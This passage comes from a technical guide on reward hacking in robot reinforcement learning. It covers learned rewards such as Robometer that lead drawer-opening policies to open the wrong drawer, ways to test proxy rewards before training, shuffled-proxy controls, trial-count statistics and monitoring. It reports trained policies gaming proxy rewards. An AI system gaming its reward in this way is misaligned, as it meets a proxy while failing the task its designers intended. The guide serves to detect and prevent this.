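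Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as training that leaves the policy with less true reward than the base policy, when the correlation r between proxy and true reward is positive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. In the drawer example, r is about 0.7 for Robometer if each rollout counts as a single action and all rollouts with the same outcome get the same score. Variation in scores within an outcome would lower r.

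Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

Δtrue / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [Δproxy / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here Δ is the change from the base policy, and σ is a reward's standard deviation under that policy. The χ² term measures how unevenly training has changed the frequencies of different behaviours. For the drawer policy at β = 1, the bound guarantees that success rises by at least 3.5 points, and in the worked example it rises by 6. But wrong-object failures also rise, by 4 points, and the bound does not reflect this because the true reward counts only successes.

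Whether the drawer policies hacked their reward by this definition therefore depends on how much harm opening the wrong drawer does. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a wrong-object failure is worth −k. Based on the average changes from training, the trained policy is worse than the initial one if k exceeds 10.2/10.9 = 0.94 for Robometer, or 5.9/11.6 = 0.51 for RoboReward. If the upper drawer holds only tea towels, k may be near zero and training was an improvement, but training may have made the robot worse if the drawer holds glasses that fall out. The two selectors trained with GRPO succeeded less often than the initial selector, so they were worse for any positive k.

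### Imitating the rollouts that a proxy selects

A policy can also exploit a proxy without reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues, for example, used a learned score to choose rollouts for the policy to imitate. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses an exact version of this method, in which the new policy takes each action as often as the old one did in its successful rollouts. If the success labels are correct, this cannot lower the success rate. The proof does not cover errors from limited data or imperfect training.

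With true labels, the size of the improvement depends on what Russo calls action-influence, I. This is the variance of the success probability across the policy's actions, divided by the square of its mean. It is zero if every action is equally likely to succeed. If a proxy supplies the labels, then in any given situation

improvement with proxy labels / improvement with true labels = √(I_proxy / I_true) · ρ

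where ρ is the correlation, across actions, between the true and the proxy probability of success. A proxy can speed up learning by distinguishing more sharply between actions, but only if it favours the right ones.

Suppose a robot reaches for the middle drawer 20% of the time, the upper drawer 20% of the time, and neither 60% of the time. Reaching for the middle drawer succeeds 80% of the time, and the other choices never succeed. A reward model labels 80% of middle-drawer attempts and 90% of upper-drawer attempts as successes. Then I_true is 4.0, I_proxy is 1.5 and ρ is 0.55, so training improves the success rate by about a third as much as it would with true labels. The success rate rises from 16% to 38%, whereas true labels would raise it to 80%. The robot now reaches for the upper drawer 53% of the time.

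If ρ is negative, imitation makes the policy worse. A designer can cause this by setting the score a rollout needs to count as a success too high. In an example by Russo, a policy chooses at random among 100 options. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often land near 0 or 1. A moderately high threshold selects the reliable option and works better than labels that reflect the true reward. An extremely high threshold selects the volatile options, because they come close to 1 more often than the reliable one does, and performance falls below its starting level.

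Training only on rollouts above a strict score threshold would also have backfired in the second drawer study, because the robot opened the wrong drawer in 13 of the 16 rollouts that Robometer scored highest.

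## Testing a proxy before training on it

A single training run on the drawer task used 5,040 rollouts, and a designer who waits until the end may find that the robot has learned to open the wrong drawer. She can often catch such problems before training by recording a few hundred rollouts of the initial policy and scoring them with the candidate reward. This works because training at first mostly reinforces behaviours the initial policy already shows that score above average, and the scored rollouts reveal which ones those are.

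### Defining success and failure in advance

The designer should first define success in terms that don't involve the reward. Luo and colleagues used position thresholds to sort every drawer rollout into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, so two people with the same recording would classify it the same way. A designer who chose the thresholds after seeing the scores could adjust them until the reward looked good.

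Published failure counts can help identify likely failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sorts the failures of two models, π0.5 and GR00T, by type. On a variant of LIBERO-Long, the robot got stuck or made no progress in 24.5% of π0.5's 110 failures and 30.2% of GR00T's 169. On a physical robot, this type made up only 12.2% of GR00T's failures, so the shares don't carry over from one setting to another. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that robots fell into repetition loops more often when packing several objects or sorting by colour than when moving a pen.

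Any such list will have gaps. Luo and colleagues' definition of a wrong-object failure covers opening the upper drawer further but not closing it. Yet in one episode from an earlier experiment, which had optimised a learned reward, the robot pushed the upper drawer shut and never opened the middle one. A designer can look for unlisted failures by watching every failed rollout that scores above a fixed level, which Luo and colleagues set at 0.5 for Robometer.

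### Scoring behaviour that should earn little

The initial policy may rarely show the behaviours that would game a reward, so the designer should produce examples of them herself by steering the robot, scripting its movements or editing recordings.

| Behaviour | Way to produce it | Rewards it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | Send no movement commands | Smoothness, per-step confidence, progress scores that track time |
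| Acting on the wrong object | Steer the robot by hand | Reward models, mutual information |
| Opening and closing repeatedly | Script the cycle | Progress rewards that pay only for positive changes |
| Stopping just short of the goal | Halt a success at 90% | Progress levels paid at every step |
| Blocking the camera | Park the gripper in front of it | Any reward computed from images |

A reward designer should compare total rewards over whole rollouts. Suppose a reward gives 10 points for success and up to 0.2 per decision for smoothness. A robot that finishes in 20 decisions gets at most 14 points, while one that stands still for all 75 decisions of a rollout gets 15.

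Each of these behaviours should score below the average rollout of the initial policy. If one scores above the average successful rollout, the reward needs changing before any training, because strong optimisation would train the policy towards that behaviour instead of the task.

### Comparing rollouts of the same task

A designer might next check whether the proxy correlates with success. The result can mislead her if she pools different tasks, as in this constructed example with 200 rollouts:

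| Task | Confidence (mean log-probability) | Rollouts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.1 | 50 | 45 |
| Easy | −0.3 | 50 | 45 |
| Hard | −0.7 | 50 | 15 |
| Hard | −0.9 | 50 | 15 |

Across all 200 rollouts, the policy's confidence has a correlation of 0.58 with success and separates successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.81. Within each task, the correlation is zero and the AUROC is 0.5. The pooled figures are higher only because the policy is more confident on the easy task.

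GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, so it would gain nothing from this proxy. The most confident of eight rollouts succeeds 90% of the time on the easy task and 30% of the time on the hard one, the same as a rollout chosen at random. A method that pools the tasks would do no better. If it kept the more confident half of all 200 rollouts, 90% of them would be successes, but all the kept rollouts would come from the easy task.

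Averaging within bins makes the misleading correlation stronger. The four rows of the table have success rates of 90%, 90%, 30% and 30%, which correlate with the confidence values at 0.95. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report binned correlations of 0.71 to 0.94 between mutual information and accuracy on image questions. They removed questions that the model could answer without the image, which rules out one confounder. But the bins contain different questions, so differences in difficulty could still produce part of the correlation. The same concern applies to the 2,000 LIBERO rollouts in which Chen and colleagues found that confidence was associated with success.

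To remove the effect of scene difficulty, the designer can run the policy several times from each starting scene, subtract the scene's average score and average outcome from those of each attempt, and correlate the differences. Scenes in which every attempt has the same outcome contribute nothing. With eight attempts per scene, about 57% of scenes have mixed outcomes when the success rate is 90%, and about 94% do when it is 30%.

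### Rollout length and scene as confounders

Many simulators end a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds but continue a failed one until time runs out. A score that only favoured shorter rollouts would then separate successes from failures perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

Length can also affect a score indirectly. *SAFE* (2025), a method for detecting VLA failures, ranks rollouts by the highest failure score they reach at any step, so longer rollouts have more chances to reach a high value. If noise crosses a threshold at 1% of steps, it will do so at least once in 39% of 50-step rollouts and 87% of 200-step rollouts.

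The designer should therefore test how well rollout length alone predicts success. If it does so as well as her reward, the reward's accuracy isn't evidence that it recognises success. She can also score the same number of steps in every rollout, or let the simulator continue after a success. Continuing is better for reward models that need to see the final result. Luo and colleagues' drawer rollouts all last 300 simulator steps, so length can't explain their scores.

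The scene can also confound a test by revealing the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that demonstrations for different tasks can easily differ slightly in camera position, background or set-up. If every recording of one cabinet comes with the same instruction, a score that doesn't use the instruction looks as accurate as one that does.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues show that imitation loss barely penalises a policy for ignoring the instruction when the image nearly determines what the instruction will be. Suppose operators ask for the middle drawer 95% of the time and the upper drawer the other 5%. A policy could ignore the instruction and open the two drawers in those proportions. Its imitation loss, measured by log-probability, would be only 0.29 bits above the minimum, but it would fail 95% of the requests for the upper drawer.

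A good test set therefore contains scenes in which several instructions are possible. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tests policies by keeping the image fixed and varying the instruction. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, give a policy the instruction for another task in the same scene and measure how much of its success disappears. For OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, all the success on LIBERO-Goal depended on the instruction, but much less of the success on the other LIBERO suites did. A proxy that tracks success on those suites may therefore be a poor measure of how well a policy follows instructions.

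### Splitting the AUROC by type of failure

A high AUROC can hide a serious weakness even when the designer has dealt with these confounders. AUROC is an average over pairs of one success and one failure, so it splits exactly by type of failure:

AUROC (all failures) = λ · AUROC (wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) · AUROC (other failures)

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Of the 424 failures in the initial drawer policy's 512 rollouts, 72 were wrong-object failures, so λ is 0.17. Robometer had an AUROC of 0.539 against these and 0.914 against the rest:

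0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Most of the high aggregate, 0.850, comes from recognising that a robot that achieved little has failed. The 95% interval for the 0.539 on successes versus wrong-object failures runs from 0.45 to 0.63, so Robometer may not have separated the two at all. Even if it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the aggregate would still have been 0.76.

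In Luo and colleagues' second drawer study, the reward did rank wrong-object failures above successes more often than not:

| Rollouts | Wrong-object share of failures | AUROC, wrong-object failures | AUROC, other failures | AUROC, all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, initial policy | 17% | 0.539 | 0.914 | 0.850 |
| Second study, initial and trained policies | 25% | 0.372 | 0.959 | 0.813 |

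The aggregate also depends on the policy that produced the rollouts. If only 5% of the failures in the first study had involved the wrong object, the same reward would have had an AUROC of 0.90. A reward model's published accuracy may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on a particular robot's failures.

### A four-step check for wrong-object failures

The split shows whether a reward can tell two outcomes apart, but not whether training will make the bad one more frequent. The check by Luo and colleagues addresses that directly:

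1. Run the initial policy once on each test scene.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the candidate reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the rollouts they compete with.

Two outcomes compete if the policy can replace one with the other, so the comparison includes all rollouts in the drawer task but only target stacks in the stacking task.

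Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine studies. "Re-rendered" means software returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position before Robometer scored the images. The last column compares the change in wrong-object failures with the change under a reward for true task completion, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Study | Wrong-object score | Success score | Score of all rollouts | Prediction | Wrong-object rate | Difference from true reward |
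|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer 1, Robometer* | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.32 | Rise | 14% → 25% | +9.2 ± 3.8 |
| Drawer 1, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | Rise | 14% → 26% | +9.7 ± 3.5 |
| Drawer 1, Robometer's own recipe | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.63 | Rise | 14% → 25% | +9.2 ± 3.6 |
| Drawer 2, Robometer* | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.34 | Rise | 17% → 20% | +5.3 ± 2.8 |
| Drawer 1, re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.27 | No rise | 14% → 16% | 0.0 ± 2.9 |
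| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | Rise | 20% → 69% | +68.8 ± 8.1 |
| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.34 | No rise | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, near-red or blue decoy | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.30 | No rise | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy, re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.19 | No rise | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

All nine predictions were right. Luo and colleagues made seven of them before training and the two marked with an asterisk afterwards. The chance of getting all seven right by coin toss is 1 in 128. But the studies share tasks, initial policies and reward models, and all come from one team, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent tests would be.

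Comparing against the average of all rollouts would have led the designer to wrongly flag two of the stacking placements, and comparing against successes alone would have led her to pass Robometer in the first drawer study. She can rearrange the scene to find out which options the policy is choosing between. When Luo and colleagues swapped the target and the near-red decoy, the share of stacks made from the first position barely changed, from 74% to 78% in one scene and from 17% to 23% in another, so the policy was choosing a position rather than a cube.

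The check predicts the direction of a change but not its size. In the first drawer study, the wrong-object score exceeded the average by 0.29 for Robometer, 0.16 for RoboReward and 0.07 for Robometer's recipe, yet all three rewards produced about the same increase. One likely reason is that the training algorithm standardised the advantages, which removes most of the effect of a reward's scale.

The check used between 120 and 512 rollouts, or 2 to 10% of one training run. Simulator state can supply the labels automatically, and on a physical robot a person can label that many videos by hand. On videos of 120 real drawer trials with the initial policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials. There were only 10 wrong-object failures and 13 successes, but the gap between 0.59 and 0.10 is too large to be chance.

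### Choosing the best of N rollouts

An average can't show what will happen under stronger optimisation, when the highest scores matter most. To test the proxy under those conditions, the designer can draw N recorded rollouts at random, pick the one with the highest proxy score and check whether it succeeded. She repeats this many times for each N to estimate the success rate. Larger values of N imitate stronger optimisation without training anything.

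In the earlier constructed example, wrong-object failures either all scored 0.61 or were split evenly between 0.42 and 0.80. Applied to those two versions, the test gives:

| N | Success, equal scores | Wrong object, equal scores | Success, varied scores | Wrong object, varied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | 31% | 21% | 29% | 24% |
| 4 | 53% | 25% | 42% | 36% |
| 8 | 78% | 17% | 45% | 50% |
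| 16 | 95% | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| 32 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 10% | 90% |

The four-step check would flag both versions equally because their averages are the same, but choosing the best of N distinguishes them. When scores are equal, success keeps rising as N grows, but when they vary, it peaks around N = 8 and then falls sharply. A designer who stopped at N = 4 would not see the drop.

Robometer's real scores resemble the version that collapses. Luo and colleagues ranked the 20,992 rollouts from the second drawer study:

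| Rollouts kept | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,992 | 30% | 17% |
| Top 256 | 39% | 61% |
| Top 64 | 36% | 64% |
| Top 16 | 19% | 81% |

Moderate selection raised the success rate, and stricter selection lowered it. A designer with only 512 rollouts can't measure the effect of very strict selection this well, because when N is large, the same few high-scoring rollouts are selected in nearly every draw. She should also draw each group from a single starting scene where possible, because otherwise the proxy may be selecting easy scenes.

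Comparing the highest-scoring rollouts with the lowest-scoring ones and a random set also helps. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did this while training their image-question model, which used mutual information to choose which descriptions to continue. Average accuracy was 70.2% with the highest-scoring descriptions, 68.7% with random ones and 68.0% with the lowest-scoring ones. But the lowest-scoring descriptions did slightly better than random ones on two of the three groups of benchmarks, so the evidence for a consistent ranking is weaker than the averages suggest.

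A policy can also choose among candidate actions while the robot is moving. Li, Tan and colleagues gave OpenVLA several wordings of an instruction at every step and executed the action in which it was most confident. With three reworded instructions, it succeeded 57.6% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a single rewording and 85.6% for the exact wording from training. But confidence was a poor guide to the best wording. When they added the training wording as a fourth choice, the most confident action came from that wording only 37% of the time, against 25% by chance, and success was 13 points lower than with the training wording alone.

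### Changing the proxy or the task alone

Correlations in recorded data can't rule out every confounder, so the designer should also run experiments. She can raise the proxy without otherwise changing the task and check whether the robot succeeds more often. For example, she can raise smoothness by filtering the robot's commands, or confidence by making the policy take its most probable action instead of sampling.

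Li, Tan and colleagues' results for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial compare sampling actions with always taking the most probable one. With the training instruction, the success rate was 3.6 points lower under sampling (95% interval for the change, −8.8 to +1.6). With a reworded instruction, it was about 4 points higher. Choosing more probable actions therefore brought no clear gain, but this test changes individual actions and may miss the benefit of a policy that becomes confident through learning.

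Another test keeps the outcome the same and changes something irrelevant, such as the lighting, the camera angle or the wording of the instruction. The score should barely move. A person needs to check the reworded instructions, however. In a study by Li, Tan and colleagues, one of the researchers judged that 78 of 240 reworded instructions had changed the task, although a language model had approved all of them.

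The reverse test changes whether the behaviour counts as a success and leaves almost everything else alone. The simplest way is to keep the video and change the instruction. Luo and colleagues did this with 3,584 drawer rollouts and obtained these average Robometer scores:

| Instruction | Rollouts that opened the middle drawer | Rollouts that opened only the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
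| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

For the instruction "open the top drawer", only the rollouts in the last column did as instructed, yet they score lower than the others. RoboReward failed the same test, scoring the wrong drawer 4.91 out of 5 and the right one 4.83.

In a simulator, the designer can change the scene after the rollout. When Luo and colleagues returned the drawers that the instruction didn't mention to their starting positions and re-rendered the images, the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-object failures, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes. Most of the reward for wrong-object failures therefore came from the movement of those drawers.

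### Behaviour missing from the initial rollouts

A reward can pass all these tests and still go wrong, because training can create behaviour that the initial policy never showed. Reweighting recorded rollouts can't predict such behaviour. For the simulator's completion reward in the first drawer study, the reweighting formula predicted that wrong-object failures would fall by 2.5 points, but they rose by 1.9 ± 3.3. For a success classifier in the second study, it predicted that success would rise by 33 points, about twice the actual gain of 16.

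Rare behaviour is a similar problem. If the initial policy does something in 0.1% of its rollouts, a sample of 512 rollouts has a 60% chance of missing it. Suppose that behaviour scores 1.0 and a typical rollout scores 0.32. At β = 0.1, the closed form multiplies its odds relative to a typical rollout by exp(6.8), or about 900. The designer's scripted behaviours give some protection, but only against exploits she thought of.

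A reward computed from the current policy, such as the policy's confidence, changes as the policy learns. Tests on the initial rollouts therefore apply only to the first updates, and the designer has to repeat them on fresh rollouts as training proceeds.

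## Checking after training that real performance improved

Tests on the initial policy's rollouts can rule out a bad proxy, but to show that a promising one helps, the designer has to train one policy with it and another without it, then compare them. Comparing the policy before and after training isn't enough, because the success reward may have produced most of the improvement, as it did in VLLR.

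### Four policies to compare

A comparison that isolates the proxy's effect needs four policies:

- the initial policy
- a policy fine-tuned on the success flag alone
- a policy fine-tuned on the success flag plus the proxy
- a policy fine-tuned on the success flag plus a shuffled proxy

Shuffling the proxy means scoring every rollout as usual, then randomly reassigning the scores among rollouts from the same starting scene. The scores keep their average and spread but no longer depend on what the robot did. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail, the group gets the same eight advantages as with the real proxy, but attached to different rollouts.

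Suppose the four policies succeed in 40%, 60%, 70% and 65% of test rollouts, in the order listed. These numbers are invented, but they show what each difference means:

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Success only vs initial | +20 | Benefit of fine-tuning on the success flag |
| Real proxy vs success only | +10 | Benefit of adding the proxy, for whatever reason |
| Shuffled proxy vs success only | +5 | Effect of extra variation in the reward |
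| Real proxy vs shuffled proxy | +5 | Value of the information in the scores |
| Real proxy vs initial | +30 | All of these effects together |

If the proxy correlates with success, shuffling also destroys that correlation. To test whether the proxy adds anything beyond the success flag, a designer can shuffle only among rollouts with the same outcome.

The shuffled condition is necessary because random rewards can improve learning. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) added random noise with an average of zero to the reward and reduced it during training. This improved the performance of PPO and SAC, another common algorithm, on simulated control tasks, including some with mobile manipulators and robot hands. They attribute this to the noise pushing the updates in random directions, so that the robot tries more varied behaviour. Random quality scores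 had a similar effect in Deng and colleagues' can-moving task.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that GRPO with randomly assigned rewards raised a language model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. They attribute this to GRPO's clipping, which can amplify behaviour the model already favours. The explanation is disputed. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the gains did not carry over to other model families, and that the model may have seen the test problems before.

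The effect also depends on the initial policy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of one language model on identical rollouts with identical random rewards and got different results. A designer therefore has to run the shuffled condition with her own initial policy.

Published comparisons often have fewer conditions. *DenseReward* (2026) compares PPO trained on LIBERO's success signal with PPO trained on that signal plus a learned progress score, and reports "competitive or improved performance". It has no condition with shuffled progress scores, so some of any improvement could come from the extra variation in the reward.

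*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a language model to do research, uses a design that takes less compute. It split one training run at step 650 and continued one branch with a reward for citations and the other without it. At step 1,300 the average scores were 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. But both branches had received the citation reward before the split, so the comparison can't show whether the reward helped early on.

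### Matching the conditions

The three fine-tuned policies should start from the same initial policy and use the same number of rollouts and updates. The designer should also spend the same effort tuning each one. Luo and colleagues matched their drawer policies in this way and tested each after iteration 40 on the same set of starting scenes.

Using the same trials to choose a checkpoint and to measure its success rate can overstate performance. If a designer tests ten checkpoints with 50 trials each and reports the best, a policy that succeeds 60% of the time at every checkpoint will appear to succeed about 70% of the time. She can avoid this by using one set of scenes to choose the checkpoint and another to measure its success rate.

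Evaluating a single checkpoint can't show whether a proxy reward improves the final policy or only makes learning faster. *AtomicRL* (2026) reports that dense rewards sped up early learning on LIBERO-Long but helped less as the policy improved, perhaps because they diluted the success signal. The designer should therefore compare policies trained with and without the proxy at several points in training.

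The final measure should be one that no condition used as a reward. All three fine-tuned policies learned from the success flag, so the flag can't be the only evidence of improvement. In RoboTwin's can task, the flag counted pushing the pot towards the can as a success. A person can judge recordings without knowing which policy produced them, or the simulator can record quantities that don't affect the flag, such as how far the pot moved.

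### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the true success rate is 60% with the success flag alone and 70% with the proxy. The number of trials needed for each policy is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21)/0.01 = 353 trials per policy. At two minutes a trial, testing all four policies would take 47 hours.

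Robot evaluations are usually much smaller. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, give a typical range of 10 to 60 trials, and Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, give 20 to 30. The same approximation shows what 30 trials can detect:

| True success rates | Trials per policy for 80% power | Power with 30 trials per policy |
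|---|---|---|
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 7% |
| 60% and 70% | 353 | 13% |
| 60% and 80% | 79 | 41% |
| 60% and 90% | 29 | 82% |

With 30 trials each, the 60% policy would also record more successes than the 70% policy about one time in six.

In a test by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, OpenVLA put a carrot on a plate in 76 of 100 trials, and another open policy, Octo, did so in 68. They could not determine which policy was better with any of the statistical tests they tried. They estimate that if those were the true success rates, they would need about 500 trials per policy to decide confidently.

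Testing both policies on the same starting scenes can reduce the number of trials needed. Two policies with success rates of 60% and 70% would have different outcomes in 46% of scenes if their results were independent. If they differ in only 30% of scenes, because some scenes are easy or hard for both, a paired test needs about 230 scenes.

Testing more pairs of policies requires more trials. Four policies make six pairs, and keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5% means testing each pair at a significance level of about 0.8%. Detecting the rise from 60% to 70% then takes about 545 trials per policy. If the designer decides in advance to compare the real proxy only with success alone and with the shuffled proxy, she can test each comparison at 2.5% and needs about 430 trials per policy. But the real and shuffled proxies may differ by less than ten points. Detecting the five-point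 difference in the invented example would take about 1,370 trials per policy, even if it were the only comparison.

### Stopping a comparison early

If a designer runs 20 trials, checks the result and adds more trials when it is unclear, a false positive becomes more likely. With an ordinary 5% test, checking at five equally spaced points raises the risk to about 14%. A sequential test allows repeated checks while keeping the risk within the chosen limit.

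STEP, the sequential test by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, applies to success and failure counts. The designer chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable error rate. Software then calculates which combinations of successes justify stopping after each trial. When two towel-folding policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, STEP needed the first 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the chosen maximum. Separating success rates of 0% and 3% on a simulated stacking task took 225 trials per policy, with a stricter error rate of 1%.

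Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend sequential testing to partial credit and continuous scores. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each policy has done another trial, the update is

X_new = X_old · [1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀)]

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new policy and the baseline, between 0 and 1. The method sets the factor ξ, also between 0 and 1, from earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, X has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The designer can therefore stop when it does. If ξ stayed at 0.5, each pair of trials in which only the new policy succeeded would multiply X by 1.5, and eight such pairs without a reverse result would be enough.

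On five hardware tasks, N-SCORE with partial credit settled four comparisons using 286 trials in total. STEP with success flags settled two using 376 trials, and a fixed plan would have used 500. But more partial credit doesn't always mean more successes. A policy that always opens a drawer 90% of the way averages 0.9 but never opens it fully, while one that opens it fully in 80% of trials and otherwise does nothing averages 0.8. If the proxy is a progress score, partial credit is also close to what training optimised, so the designer should base her conclusion on success.

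AnyRank, a method by Badithela and colleagues, ranks several policies at once. It divides the allowed risk of error among pairs of policies. Once it settles a pair, it reassigns that pair's share to the undecided pairs, and it prioritises the policies that still need testing. Simulation results can guide the initial division. If the simulator is wrong, the test takes longer but its error limit still holds. AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other statistically rigorous methods.

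All of these methods assume independent trials under the same conditions. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues also warn that statistical significance can itself become a target, which is another case of Goodhart's law.

### Uncertainty between training runs

Statistical tests on trials compare particular trained networks. Even 10,000 trials can't show that a reward would produce a better policy again, because another random seed might give a different result. If each of R training runs gets n trials, the standard error of the average success rate is

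√[σ²/R + p(1 − p)/(R · n)]

where p is the average success rate and σ is the standard deviation of the true success rate between runs. For an invented σ of 5 points and a success rate of 60%, 1,500 trials give:

| Training runs | Trials per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 5.2 points |
| 3 | 500 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 300 | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 150 | 2.0 points |

With three runs, even unlimited trials would only reduce the error to 2.9 points. A designer with a single run can't estimate σ.

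Luo and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling both the training runs and the test scenes, to include the uncertainty from each. With only three runs, this method understates the variance between runs by a third on average.

Luo and colleagues also used a permutation test, which counts the ways to split the runs between two rewards. With three runs per reward, the test cannot reach the 5% level, because there are only 20 ways to split six runs and even a perfect separation has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. Four runs per reward lower the minimum to 2.9%. With eight runs per reward, they obtained a probability of 0.0002 for the difference in wrong-object failures between Robometer and the completion measure.

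### Errors that more trials do not cure

More trials reduce random error, but a biased measurement stays biased. Bora found several such biases while training the simulated humanoid.

A robot was trained to lift a foot, and a foot-height measure reached 61–69% of its target during training. Without the random noise that training adds to actions, the policy didn't lift the foot at all. The noise shifted the ankle's target angle by about 40 degrees, which tipped the foot onto its toe while it still bore weight and raised the foot's centre of mass. Bora recommends testing the policy without this noise and counting height only when the foot presses on the ground with less than 1 newton of force.

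The policy should also run the same way in the test as it will in use. Luo and colleagues trained their diffusion policies with five denoising steps, then repeated the test with the original 100-step procedure and still found more wrong-object failures.

In another test, Bora pushed many walking robots at once to see how many would fall. A push of 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side knocked over only 50%. All the robots had started together, so each push caught them at the same point in their stride, and the weaker push happened to arrive at a bad moment. Adding robots would only have measured that moment more precisely. When Bora pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window, longer than one step cycle, the falls increased with the strength of the push:

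| Push | Falls while walking | Falls while standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

Averages can also hide a failure. To teach the robot a leg lift, Bora used a curriculum, which makes training harder as the policy improves. The required movement grew whenever the tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. The average was only 0.06–0.07 radians, although the lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees, or 1.03 radians. A miss of that size during 30% of the motion adds 0.3 × 1.03/10 = 0.03 radians to the average. The hip alone would have had to miss by 8.3 radians, more than a full turn, to raise the average to 0.25.

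A check for falls didn't catch the problem, because a robot that keeps both feet on the ground doesn't fall. The curriculum raised the difficulty seven times, about as fast as its rate limit allowed, and never blocked an increase. Bora recommends logging blocked increases, because a check that always passes gives no evidence of skill. The proposed replacement uses the largest error among the joints that should move and requires the foot to leave the ground.

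A curriculum can also make training curves impossible to compare. When Bora began a new training stage from a saved policy, the software had not saved the difficulty level, so the top commanded speed fell from 1.7 to 1.0 m/s and didn't rise again for 2,000 iterations. Comparing policies on a fixed set of test conditions avoids this problem.

The statistic should also match the claim. One of Bora's scripts reported the strongest push the robot survived in any direction, which looked like evidence that it was safe in every direction, but 38% of the robots fell when pushed in another direction.

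### Monitoring during training

The designer can find many problems before training ends by testing the policy at regular intervals on a fixed set of scenes. One plot should show the proxy, the true success rate and the rate of each type of failure. In the drawer task, the proxy and the success rate both rose, so the designer would have seen the damage only in the separate curve for wrong-object failures. In their second drawer study, Luo and colleagues found that successes and wrong-object failures were already replacing other types of failure at the first checkpoint they tested. Detecting a rise from 14% to 25% with 80% power takes about 200 rollouts per checkpoint.

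Automatic alarms can help, but they miss some kinds of gaming. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested six detectors on games and simulated control tasks. One detector tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over 50 time steps and raises an alarm when it drops by more than 0.5. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the combined system caught 81.7% of the reward hacking, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct.

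This kind of correlation alarm would probably have missed the wrong-object failures. If Robometer's average score for each outcome stayed the same during training, the correlation between its score and success across rollouts would have fallen only from 0.70 to 0.62.

People should watch some rollouts at each checkpoint, including a random sample and those with the highest proxy scores. If a new behaviour appears in 10% of rollouts, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including it. The highest-scoring rollouts are more likely than a random sample to show behaviour that is still rare but raises the proxy score.

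### From simulation to the physical robot

A policy can also exploit errors in the simulator, such as unrealistic friction, so an improvement in simulation needs to be confirmed on the physical robot. The initial policy, the success-only policy and the policy trained with the proxy should all run on the robot. Testing the shuffled-proxy policy in simulation is usually enough, because it is used to answer a question about training.

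Luo and colleagues gave each training run 40 hardware trials and alternated between policies in rounds. If the lighting changes or the cabinet wears during the day, alternating spreads the effect across all the policies. Testing one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon would confound the policy with the time of day, and more trials on the same schedule wouldn't separate the two.

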